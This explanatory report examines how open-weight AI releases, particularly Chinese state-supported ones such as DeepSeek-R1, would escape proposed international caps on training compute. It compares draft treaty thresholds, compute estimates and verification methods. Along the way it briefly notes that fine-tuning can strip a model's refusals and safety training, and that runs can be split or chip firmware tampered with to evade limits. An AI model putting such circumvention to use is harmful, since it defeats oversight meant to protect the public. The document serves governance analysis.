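# State-Backed Open-Weight AI Releases and Agreements to Cap Training Compute

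## Compute caps and open weights: the basic ideas

A compute cap is a proposed international limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups of researchers have drafted such limits, hoping to stop or slow the development of systems that could cause a catastrophe. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Companies in China and the United States publish many of them, and both governments encourage this. If enough capable models are already publicly available, a limit on training new ones may achieve much less than its drafters intend.

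No agreement to cap compute is in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides the full text of a draft treaty but acknowledges that the political will for it did not yet exist. The American and Chinese presidents have since discussed AI at two summits. The first, in September 2026, produced a dialogue but no binding agreement, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). The second, in November, produced a shared view on keeping humans involved in military decisions, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

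### What a release hands over

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of a fairly short program and an enormous list of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine how the model responds to any input. The developer sets the weights by training the model on text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The program guesses the next token, and a standard procedure adjusts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The developer stops training after trillions of tokens. Running the finished model to get answers, which is called inference, uses the weights without changing them.

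The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion weights, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At one byte each, the weights take up about 670 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

Anyone who has that file can run the model without asking permission, copy it, study its internals and train it further. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, can give a model a new skill or manner, but it can also remove its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, describes how malicious users can fine-tune a model for harmful work, delete the code meant to block such work, or undo the developer's safety training. Openness also has benefits, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*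 (2026) lists two of them: a wider spread of power and easier safety research. It also puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

Nobody can take back an open-weight release. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats that as a serious obstacle for casual misusers. But a determined user will have kept a copy or will find one that somebody else has posted. A developer who discovers a flaw also can't make anyone install the corrected version. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) sums this up as "no undo button" in its report *Beyond the binary*.

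A company keeps the weights of a closed model on computers it controls, and users send questions and receive answers over the internet. The company can refuse a request, ban a customer, fix a fault for everybody at once, or switch the model off. A treaty could require any of these steps, because an identifiable company could carry them out. Closed weights can still be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed public case of this up to December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

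People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term is stricter. An open-source model comes with its essential components, such as source code, training data and documentation as well as weights, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Specialists still disagree about exactly which components the term requires. The distinction matters less for a compute cap than in debates about software freedom, because the weights are the expensive part to produce, and anyone who has them can run the model and train it further. The original data and code would mainly help someone repeat the first training run, which a cap would cover anyway.

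### Measuring training compute

Training compute, the usual measure of a training run, is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. Each operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is one FLOP (short for floating-point operation). Chip makers describe speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The two units are easy to confuse, but a cap on training compute is set in FLOP, while a cap on hardware speed is set in FLOP/s.

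For a language model, a short formula gets close to the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of weights that take part in processing each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations training takes per weight for each token. To make its guess, the program multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about twice as many, or four more.

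The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives this formula for "dense" models, in which every weight helps to process every token. DeepSeek-V3 has a different design, called a mixture of experts. It contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so that 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are active at a time. N is therefore 37 billion. DeepSeek gives D as 14.8 trillion tokens, and the sum is:

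6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion weights in the calculation would give about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times the correct figure, and might place the model on the wrong side of a legal limit.

Two other methods give roughly the same figure. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper from DeepSeek (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), puts training compute at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 14.8 trillion tokens. This is a little higher than the formula's result, presumably because it includes work that grows with the length of the text, which the formula leaves out.

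The other way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware. The Commission multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China. With the Commission's sample values for the H100 (989 trillion operations per second, at half of peak), the result is 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate is the least certain because it depends on a guess about how busy the chips were. At a third of peak, it would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the formula. The difference matters little for a rule with thresholds set in powers of ten, but it would matter to a developer trying to stay just below the threshold.

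Deciding which compute to count is harder than measuring it. For the largest models, the Commission wants cumulative compute, meaning all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to train any existing weights the developer started from and to generate private synthetic training data, even samples that were thrown away. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments, and the compute used to build the "parent" model in distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The total for a model fine-tuned from downloaded weights therefore includes the original model's compute, but the total for a new model trained on the original's outputs does not. A treaty would need its own rules for what to count, and careless rules would leave a large loophole.

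DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train for its quality. DeepSeek estimated that the training run cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly 150 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

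### Why the proposals rest on chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued for controlling AI through compute. An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute, but only compute consists of physical objects that a government can find and hold. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy. A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it contains thousands of specialised chips, can draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes, and needs large cooling systems. Whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. The chips have known speeds, so a country's computing power can be calculated mostly by counting them. Very few firms can make these chips. When the paper was written, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

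Outsiders can already make a rough count of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the computing power in Epoch AI's ownership data at that date, so an inspectorate would have few owners to inspect, at least at first.

Inspectors who find a data centre still need to learn what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says they must check that declared uses of chips are what the owner claims, and that nobody is running undeclared work in a known or secret data centre. The paper identifies six plausible ways to do this, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. Many of the technical tools still need to be built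 or tested against a determined cheat. The paper covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of chips running over multiple months. DeepSeek trained V3, which rivalled the leading closed systems of its day, on 2,048 chips, and the main stage took less than two months. That puts the run at the very bottom of the range these methods target.

A trained model is much harder to inspect for than the chips used to train it. Sastry and colleagues rated both on the same properties and scored the model low on detectability and quantifiability. They thought that running a single copy might take "only a few dozen chips". About a year later, Zhao and colleagues reported that the complete DeepSeek-V3 could run on a server with a consumer graphics card, costing around $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person to use comfortably. Inspectors could not realistically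 find every machine of that size.

### Two kinds of cap

The word "cap" covers two limits. One is the maximum number of operations, measured in FLOP, that a single training run may use. The other is the maximum computing power that one party may own or run, which a treaty can state as a number of chips or as a speed in FLOP/s. A cluster with a low speed in FLOP/s can still reach a high total in FLOP if it runs for long enough.

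*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. All four cap the compute used in a single training run, at values between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and two also cap processing speed. Training DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded only the lowest of the four compute caps.

Neither limit works well alone. A limit on training runs depends on knowing what happens inside each data centre, and the owner of a very large cluster could exceed it in days. A limit on ownership is easier to check but has to account for rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little of that hardware. A rule that bound only owners would therefore have missed one of the world's largest users of compute.

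Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their draft limits the size of training runs and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about 13 years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, so a cheater with a permitted cluster would make little progress training a model from scratch.

### Why a release escapes the cap

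Once a model's weights are released, people can use it without training one from scratch. Both kinds of cap govern the training of new models, but distributing a trained model takes almost no compute, so a government could keep every promise about training and still help to put a powerful model on millions of computers. Those who download it need only enough chips to run it or to train it a little further. Further training can take very little compute. Post-training, which turned the raw DeepSeek-V3 into a usable assistant, took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, or less than 0.2%, although developers have since put much more compute into that stage. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft targets training, and they want it in force before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control inference as well. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis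 built on the same draft, says that states would then have to monitor even small clusters if those clusters could run a catastrophically dangerous model. For a closed model, that monitoring would start with the data centres of one company and its suppliers, but for an open-weight model it would extend to every sufficiently powerful machine whose owner might have the weights.

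## What proposed caps prohibit and what they leave alone

Four proposals set numerical limits. The lowest limit, in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is a thousandth of the highest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a package of chip modifications, tracking and trade controls that would make oversized training runs physically difficult as well as illegal. The other two proposals are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both from 2025. The table's figures for these two come from the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*.

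| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires approval or a licence above | Post-training | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, given as an example | No figure | No figure | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, given as an example |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence for changes that raise capability | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
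| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

The 10²⁵ figure is the least settled. *How to Catch a GPU* lists it as a strict ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of the numbers that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it would bring "higher scrutiny". Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the group may have intended the stricter reading, but it is not yet a drafted rule.

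The speed limits can be expressed in H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for computing power equal to roughly 100 H100s and ban anything above about 10,000. Aguirre's corresponding thresholds are about 1,000 and 100,000. Running at full speed, hardware at Miotti's ceiling would need about three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, while hardware at Aguirre's would need less than four months. Aguirre's ceiling would therefore delay a banned training run without making it impractical. Scher and colleagues set no ceiling on speed, so a monitored cluster can be any size.

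### New and old models in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues attach a commentary to each article, which makes it possible to work out where a public model would stand.

The draft divides new training runs into three bands by compute. Below 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, anyone may train a model without reporting it. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first report the run to the treaty's technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing, at the site, after checking that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can demand copies of the model during and after training, and can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold, the draft bans training, though the technical body may grant exceptions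 for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

These rules apply only to training done after the treaty enters into force. The draft does not ban owning, copying or running a model trained earlier, however large. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, and according to the commentary, preventing people from using those is not feasible.

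Scher and colleagues defend a limit below the size of existing models by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships. The treaty is a fair precedent for choosing a low limit but a poor one for getting rid of existing models that exceed it, because, unlike a battleship, a file that strangers all over the world have copied cannot be scrapped.

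The draft restricts further training of models that existed before the cut-off date. It classes all such training as post-training, whatever the purpose, and bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a score for each attempt) both count as post-training. The approval rule still applies from 10²² FLOP, so owners need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP but not for smaller ones.

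The number of exempt models would grow while governments negotiated. Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to their treaty that starts with joint declarations and information exchanges between the United States and China. Talks on the training ban come in the third stage and the ban itself in the fourth. Until then, developers could train and publish models of any size.

### What would happen to DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B

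Two well-known open-weight models took more compute to train than the proposed limit would allow. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on top of DeepSeek-V3 and released it in January 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in August of that year. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, which is four and five times their Strict Threshold. The uncertainty in such estimates makes no difference here, because even the lowest estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is three times the limit.

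Under the draft, no company could train a new model on that scale, but anyone could still download these two, run them and train them a little further. A developer starting from scratch could use at most 10²⁴ FLOP, while one who added the permitted 10²³ FLOP to R1 would legally have a model with 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of cumulative training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, better methods would make up for R1's fourfold advantage in about fifteen months, so a new model trained at the limit with late-2026 methods might well match R1. It would be less likely to match open models released just before the cut-off date.

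An allowance of 10²³ FLOP is only 2.5% of R1's original training compute, but it is large compared with the post-training of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours for that stage, or between 6 × 10²¹ and 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, depending on how busy the chips were. The same work on an old model would fall below the Monitored Threshold and need no approval, and the ban would begin only at 11 to 17 times that compute. Developers have since moved to much heavier post-training, which the limit would restrict more.

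The limit also applies to each run separately. The draft's definitions contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, or for counting the compute another model uses to generate the training data. A separate article restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". This might cover some deliberate splitting of a large run, but the article restricts research, and a developer can stop one run and start another without doing any.

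Enforcement is weaker for post-training than for new models because the draft does not require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, a group with a downloaded model and about $500,000 of chips (at 2025 prices) could break the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days.

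### Running, publishing and improving a model

The draft permits inference. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the AI services they already have, and they treat continued use of chips as a reason for states to join. In a monitored data centre, inspectors only have to establish that the chips are running old models and not training new ones. Nobody monitors clusters below the 16-chip line. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 670 gigabytes of DeepSeek-V3 or R1 almost twice over, so an unmonitored cluster can run either model in full.

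One method of telling training from inference relies on the cables between chips. Training with 2025 methods required chips to exchange data much faster than inference did, so chips joined by slow connections could run inference but barely train. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that this will last. They cite work from Google DeepMind in which developers trained large models across connections a hundred times slower than before, with comparable results. As a fallback, the draft requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors can't verify what they are doing.

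Scher and colleagues leave inference alone because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem to them capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. More than a year of rapid progress has weakened that assessment. This change matters most for open-weight models, because nobody has a list of the machines that run them.

No article of the proposed agreement forbids publishing model weights. Article I commits governments not to permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence "as described in this Agreement", and the descriptions that follow cover training, chips and research. A developer could train a model at 9 × 10²³ FLOP under full inspection and then publish its weights. Inspectors can require changes before they approve a run, and could perhaps make approval conditional on a promise to keep the weights secret, but the text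 does not require this.

In their supporting material, Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take now, including the United States working with China on standards for open-weight models that might help someone make biological or similar weapons. In the second stage of their possible route to a treaty, the two governments would also notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. If "deployment" includes publication, the other government would get some warning of a release but no right to stop it.

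The draft is much stricter about publishing ideas. It restricts research that would make general-purpose models substantially more capable or cheaper to train, research into training across scattered sites, and work on better AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a banned one, which they must not fund, teach, host or publish. A technical report like DeepSeek's on V3, which explains how to train a strong model cheaply, could well fall under the ban if a company wrote it after the cut-off date, but the weights released with it would not.

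These restrictions are severe because a compute limit becomes less effective as methods improve. Besides the threefold yearly trend, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another improvement that large would let developers train a dangerous model below the threshold with little warning.

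Old models can also improve without any training, for example when somebody finds a better way to prompt them. The draft's definition of restricted training methods excludes prompting. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to track such discoveries and to test models produced by declared training so that it can adjust the thresholds. Lower thresholds would limit what people may train, but would not stop anyone from using the new prompting method on a model already on their computer.

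### States outside the agreement

For countries that don't join, the Scher draft relies mainly on controlling hardware. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make chips. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, but inspectors would monitor those chips. If a non-member moved towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy the facilities. The draft treats states that withdraw in much the same way, requiring them to give a year's notice and, before they leave, to surrender their large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable.

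The draft's measures can limit a country's computing power, but they can't stop it from getting a public model. The commentary suggests that members could also cut non-members off from AI models that companies offer over the internet, which would work for a closed model. But a non-member that wanted R1 would already have it, and so would a state that had left the agreement, since it would keep its copies of the model after handing over its chips. Such a country would lack the hardware to run the model for many users or to train it much further, which is a real constraint for the largest models.

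### The other three proposals

Al Ramiah and colleagues consider limits that chips could enforce, and two of their mechanisms bear directly on open weights. The first is a cap on FLOP built into the hardware. A small supervising processor, sealed in with each AI chip, would issue a digital receipt for the work done and attach it to the result. An inspector could trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up all the compute used to produce a finished model. That total would include every later round of training, whereas the Scher draft limits each run separately. R1 and gpt-oss-120B were trained on ordinary chips and have no receipts, so a regulator would have to assign them a starting total or forbid training them on the new chips.

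The other mechanism, model locking, is the closest these proposals come to a rule on publication. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training so that only authorised chips could run the model. The developer could train and test it but could not release it in usable form until an outside body, possibly one that includes several governments, supplied a key. Al Ramiah and colleagues would treat an unapproved release as a clear breach and suggest monitoring what known laboratories publish. They rate locking as difficult and say it needs another one to five years of research. Locking would not affect weights that are already public, because those files are unencrypted and run on any suitable machine.

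A third idea, offline licensing, could indirectly limit the use of old models. Each chip would be licensed for a fixed number of operations, then slow down or stop until its owner obtained a new licence. The chip's counter need not distinguish training from inference, so a regulator could use it to limit how much anyone runs an open model. Al Ramiah and colleagues think that a version in firmware, the built-in software that operates a chip, could be ready within a year, but that well-resourced opponents might tamper with it. It would also have no effect on chips whose owners declined the update.

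According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Miotti and Aguirre would both have an authority approve large training runs in advance, license developers or users, and fit chips with kill switches. Aguirre would also require cryptographic proof of how much compute a run consumed. On post-training, Miotti and colleagues differ from the Scher draft by requiring a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, with no FLOP threshold. This rule would cover effective fine-tuning that uses too little compute to exceed a limit of 10²³ FLOP. It would be hard to enforce, however, because someone has to know about the modification and measure its effect, and a person working at home on downloaded weights has little reason to apply for a licence.

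All three proposals would still allow new training at the scale of R1 or gpt-oss-120B. Each model took at most 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below both the example ceiling in Al Ramiah and colleagues and the level at which Miotti and Aguirre would start requiring licences based on training compute. Miotti and Aguirre would ban training outright only from 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times the compute of gpt-oss-120B. Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be legal with a licence. The ban may well start above the training compute of every open-weight model now in circulation.

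### Where to put the threshold

A lower threshold covers more training, but inspectors have to find much smaller clusters to enforce it. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, one H100 performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, so it would take about 32 of them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, 320 to reach 10²⁵, and 32,000 to reach 10²⁷. To rule out secret runs of up to a year, a regime would need to find every cluster large enough to reach its threshold in that time. That looks achievable for 10²⁷, since *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable detection at around 10,000 H100s when nobody is hiding them. The clusters needed for 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ are far below that limit, and 32 H100s fit in a few server cabinets.

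Article V of the draft treaty gives governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster above 16 H100s, but the implementation plan at the back of the same paper allows two years for the smallest ones. The Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP adds another burden, because a university group or a start-up might have to show its code and data to foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept these burdens because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and a limit set too high might fail completely.

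A high threshold would be easier to police at first, but the advantage would not last. If methods kept improving threefold a year, regulators would have to cut the limit by the same factor each year to hold capability steady. With a limit that started at 10²⁷, the smallest cluster they needed to find would shrink from 32,000 H100s to fewer than 10,000 in about thirteen months. After a little over six years, it would shrink to 32 chips, the same size as under an initial limit of 10²⁴. This is the strongest argument for pairing any cap with restrictions on research, even though those restrictions would be unpopular.

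A training cap's effect on open-weight models depends on its threshold. A treaty that set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would stop companies from training new models as large as R1, but people could still use the existing ones and modestly improve them. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, companies could keep training and publishing models far larger than R1, and each release would give the public a stronger starting point for further training.

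Governments could set a high limit at first and lower it later. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts lower the limit whenever tests show a model reaching a given level of performance with less compute than before. Under the Scher draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. Either government could therefore block a lower limit that would hold back its own companies. A lower limit would apply only to later training, so any model already published under the old limit would stay public.

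## How the Chinese state supports open releases

Chinese companies published most of the strongest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026, so the stock of public models that a cap would not affect depends a good deal on what China encourages and allows. A release is state-backed if a government funds it, encourages it or eases it by stated policy, even if nobody in government ordered it. Nearly every Chinese release meets this broad definition. How much the backing contributes is less clear, because the companies have strong reasons of their own to publish.

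### What the policy documents promise

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, made "open source and openness" one of four basic principles in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan called for companies, universities and research institutes to share their work, and for civilian and military researchers to exchange results. The council set national targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 and relied on ministries and local governments to meet them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, officials then directed an existing network of government venture capital funds towards AI, while provinces and cities used subsidies to compete for companies.

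Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the call for openness in China's 2017 AI plan meant sharing software and technical advances in general, since nobody at the time could have had the weights of large language models in mind. The plan is good evidence that Chinese officials have long favoured openness, but poor evidence that they intended early on to give away powerful models. At the time, they favoured openness mainly for the sake of self-sufficiency. According to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, the government embraced open source partly to depend less on foreign technology companies. In 2020 the industry ministry backed Gitee, a Chinese alternative to GitHub.

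The most detailed commitments date from August 2025, when the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). This set of "opinions" gives every ministry and provincial government goals to work towards but appropriates no money. It directs officials to support open-source AI communities and set up ways to assess and reward contributions, and it encourages universities to count contributions towards course credit for students and recognition for staff. It also calls for more computing power, state investment and government procurement, all of which could help closed models as much as open ones. A section on foreign relations describes AI as an international public good and calls for open-source technology and help for developing countries. A later manufacturing plan, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing"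 Special Initiative*, sets the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

In March 2026 the government repeated the promise in its annual statement to the national legislature, the *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026). It pledged support for open-source AI communities in only one sentence. In the next paragraph it promised new infrastructure projects for very large computing clusters, and in an earlier one it promised to make full use of a national venture capital fund. The statement gives sums for many things, including 250 billion yuan to help consumers trade in old goods for new ones, but none for open source.

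When he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also asked for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. His specific pledges were 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, none of which concerned model weights.

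Specialists differ in how much weight they give the open-source line, but their readings are compatible. Webster thinks it is a mistake to read the speech as a decision for open weights regardless of the risk, because Chinese policy routinely calls for both development and security, and officials have not settled how to balance them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, took the line as a sign that China was not yet ready to abandon open source, but also expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

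The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, as Xinhua reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China had proposed it a year earlier. Russia, Brazil and Indonesia joined. The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state planning commission also published an action plan that encourages countries to build open-source AI communities together, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

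*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares WAICO with the development bank that China founded a decade earlier. The bank offered members finance, while WAICO mainly offers access to models. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a bank can refuse to lend, whereas any country can download a public model without joining anything. The models also belong to companies.

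### Money, computing and customers

MERICS found that, within its AI industry, China funds semiconductors most heavily, while model developers get much less direct aid but benefit from a favourable environment. The main chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has had three phases of 139, 204 and 340 billion yuan, or 683 billion in total (roughly $100 billion). No comparable fund pays for open-weight releases, but *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University study (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that some local governments have begun to offer money and favourable policies to organisations that take part in open-source communities.

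DeepSeek's first outside funding round shows how easily outsiders can overestimate the state's share. In May 2026 newspapers reported that the Big Fund might lead the round, as in Bloomberg Law's *China's Chip Fund in Talks to Lead DeepSeek Funding, FT Says* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the money had come from the Chinese government. But when the deal closed in June at about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), the largest backer was DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with around 20 billion, according to the South China Morning Post. The business research firm Sacra puts the internet company Tencent second, with about 10 billion.

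A state-backed AI fund was the only outside investor that could invest in DeepSeek directly and keep its voting rights, as The Decoder reported in *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026) identifies it as the National AI Industry Investment Fund. The other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights and for at least five years. The fund's votes give the government a formal voice in China's best-known open-weight developer, but its power is limited because the founder controls the company.

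Local governments also subsidise computing. MERICS describes vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of what a startup pays to buy or rent computing power for training. Shenzhen, the most generous city, spends up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year on them. DeepSeek put the cost of its V3 training run at $5.6 million. A voucher for a similar run would be worth between $1.1 million and $2.8 million, and Shenzhen's yearly budget would cover half the cost of about 25 such runs. That is real help for a small company, but it would matter much less at the scale of the largest American runs. MERICS mentions no requirement that recipients publish their models.

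The state has a more direct interest in weights as a customer. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 count of at least 72 local government agencies that had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. DeepSeek reportedly installed models on some public bodies' own premises to meet their security rules. Cheung and Wang explain that a ministry, bank or army that holds the weights can run a model offline, train it further on classified data, and keep using it if the supplier cuts off service. These benefits better explain why the state wants to hold weights than why it would want them public, since a company could supply them to a ministry privately under contract. Nobody has published a total for what Chinese public bodies spend on open-weight models.

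### Diplomacy and permission

Public weights also give Chinese diplomats something cheap to offer. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this with how China helped its telecoms companies equip much of the developing world. State lenders financed the customers of Huawei and ZTE, including $1.5 billion for Ethiopia's national network from 2006, and the buyers then found it costly to change supplier. Sharma accepts that a weight file is different, because a country can keep it forever and run it on any suitable machine. Sharma argues that the dependence comes instead from Chinese cloud services and chips, engineers trained on Chinese tools, and the next version of the model, which only the developer can supply. Huawei has pledged to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa.

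Some Chinese scholars describe the aim openly. Cheung and Wang quote a law professor, Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries that accept open models as a public good will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. This is an academic's argument, not a government plan. So far, countries that use Chinese models do not depend on them heavily. Sharma notes that a ministry could still move to an American model within months, and that Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately use a mix of American and Chinese base models. In 2025, Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

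The Chinese government supports open releases by allowing them, which requires no spending but is necessary for any release to happen. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, and infers that officials did not regard the risks of the releases up to July 2026 as unacceptable. The government has already exercised its power over technology companies. Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that some DeepSeek executives faced travel restrictions, and point to the campaign that began in late 2020, when the government brought large technology companies under tighter control.

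When the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he had not expected China still to allow such a capable model to be released with open weights. People who follow Chinese AI closely offer two explanations. Webster thinks officials have little fear that dissidents will use open models, because anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to go through platforms that check identities and monitor users. A senior engineer at Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. This second argument would weaken if the United States lost its lead.

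### The releases and how widely they spread

Chinese developers started out as borrowers. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, many of them built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Alibaba published its own Qwen models from 2023, and DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, but the release that changed opinion abroad was DeepSeek-R1 the following month. It performed well enough, and cost so little to run, that investors wiped more off the value of the chip maker Nvidia in a day than any American company had ever lost. Three other developers published major models within about six months. Meinhardt and colleagues give these details:

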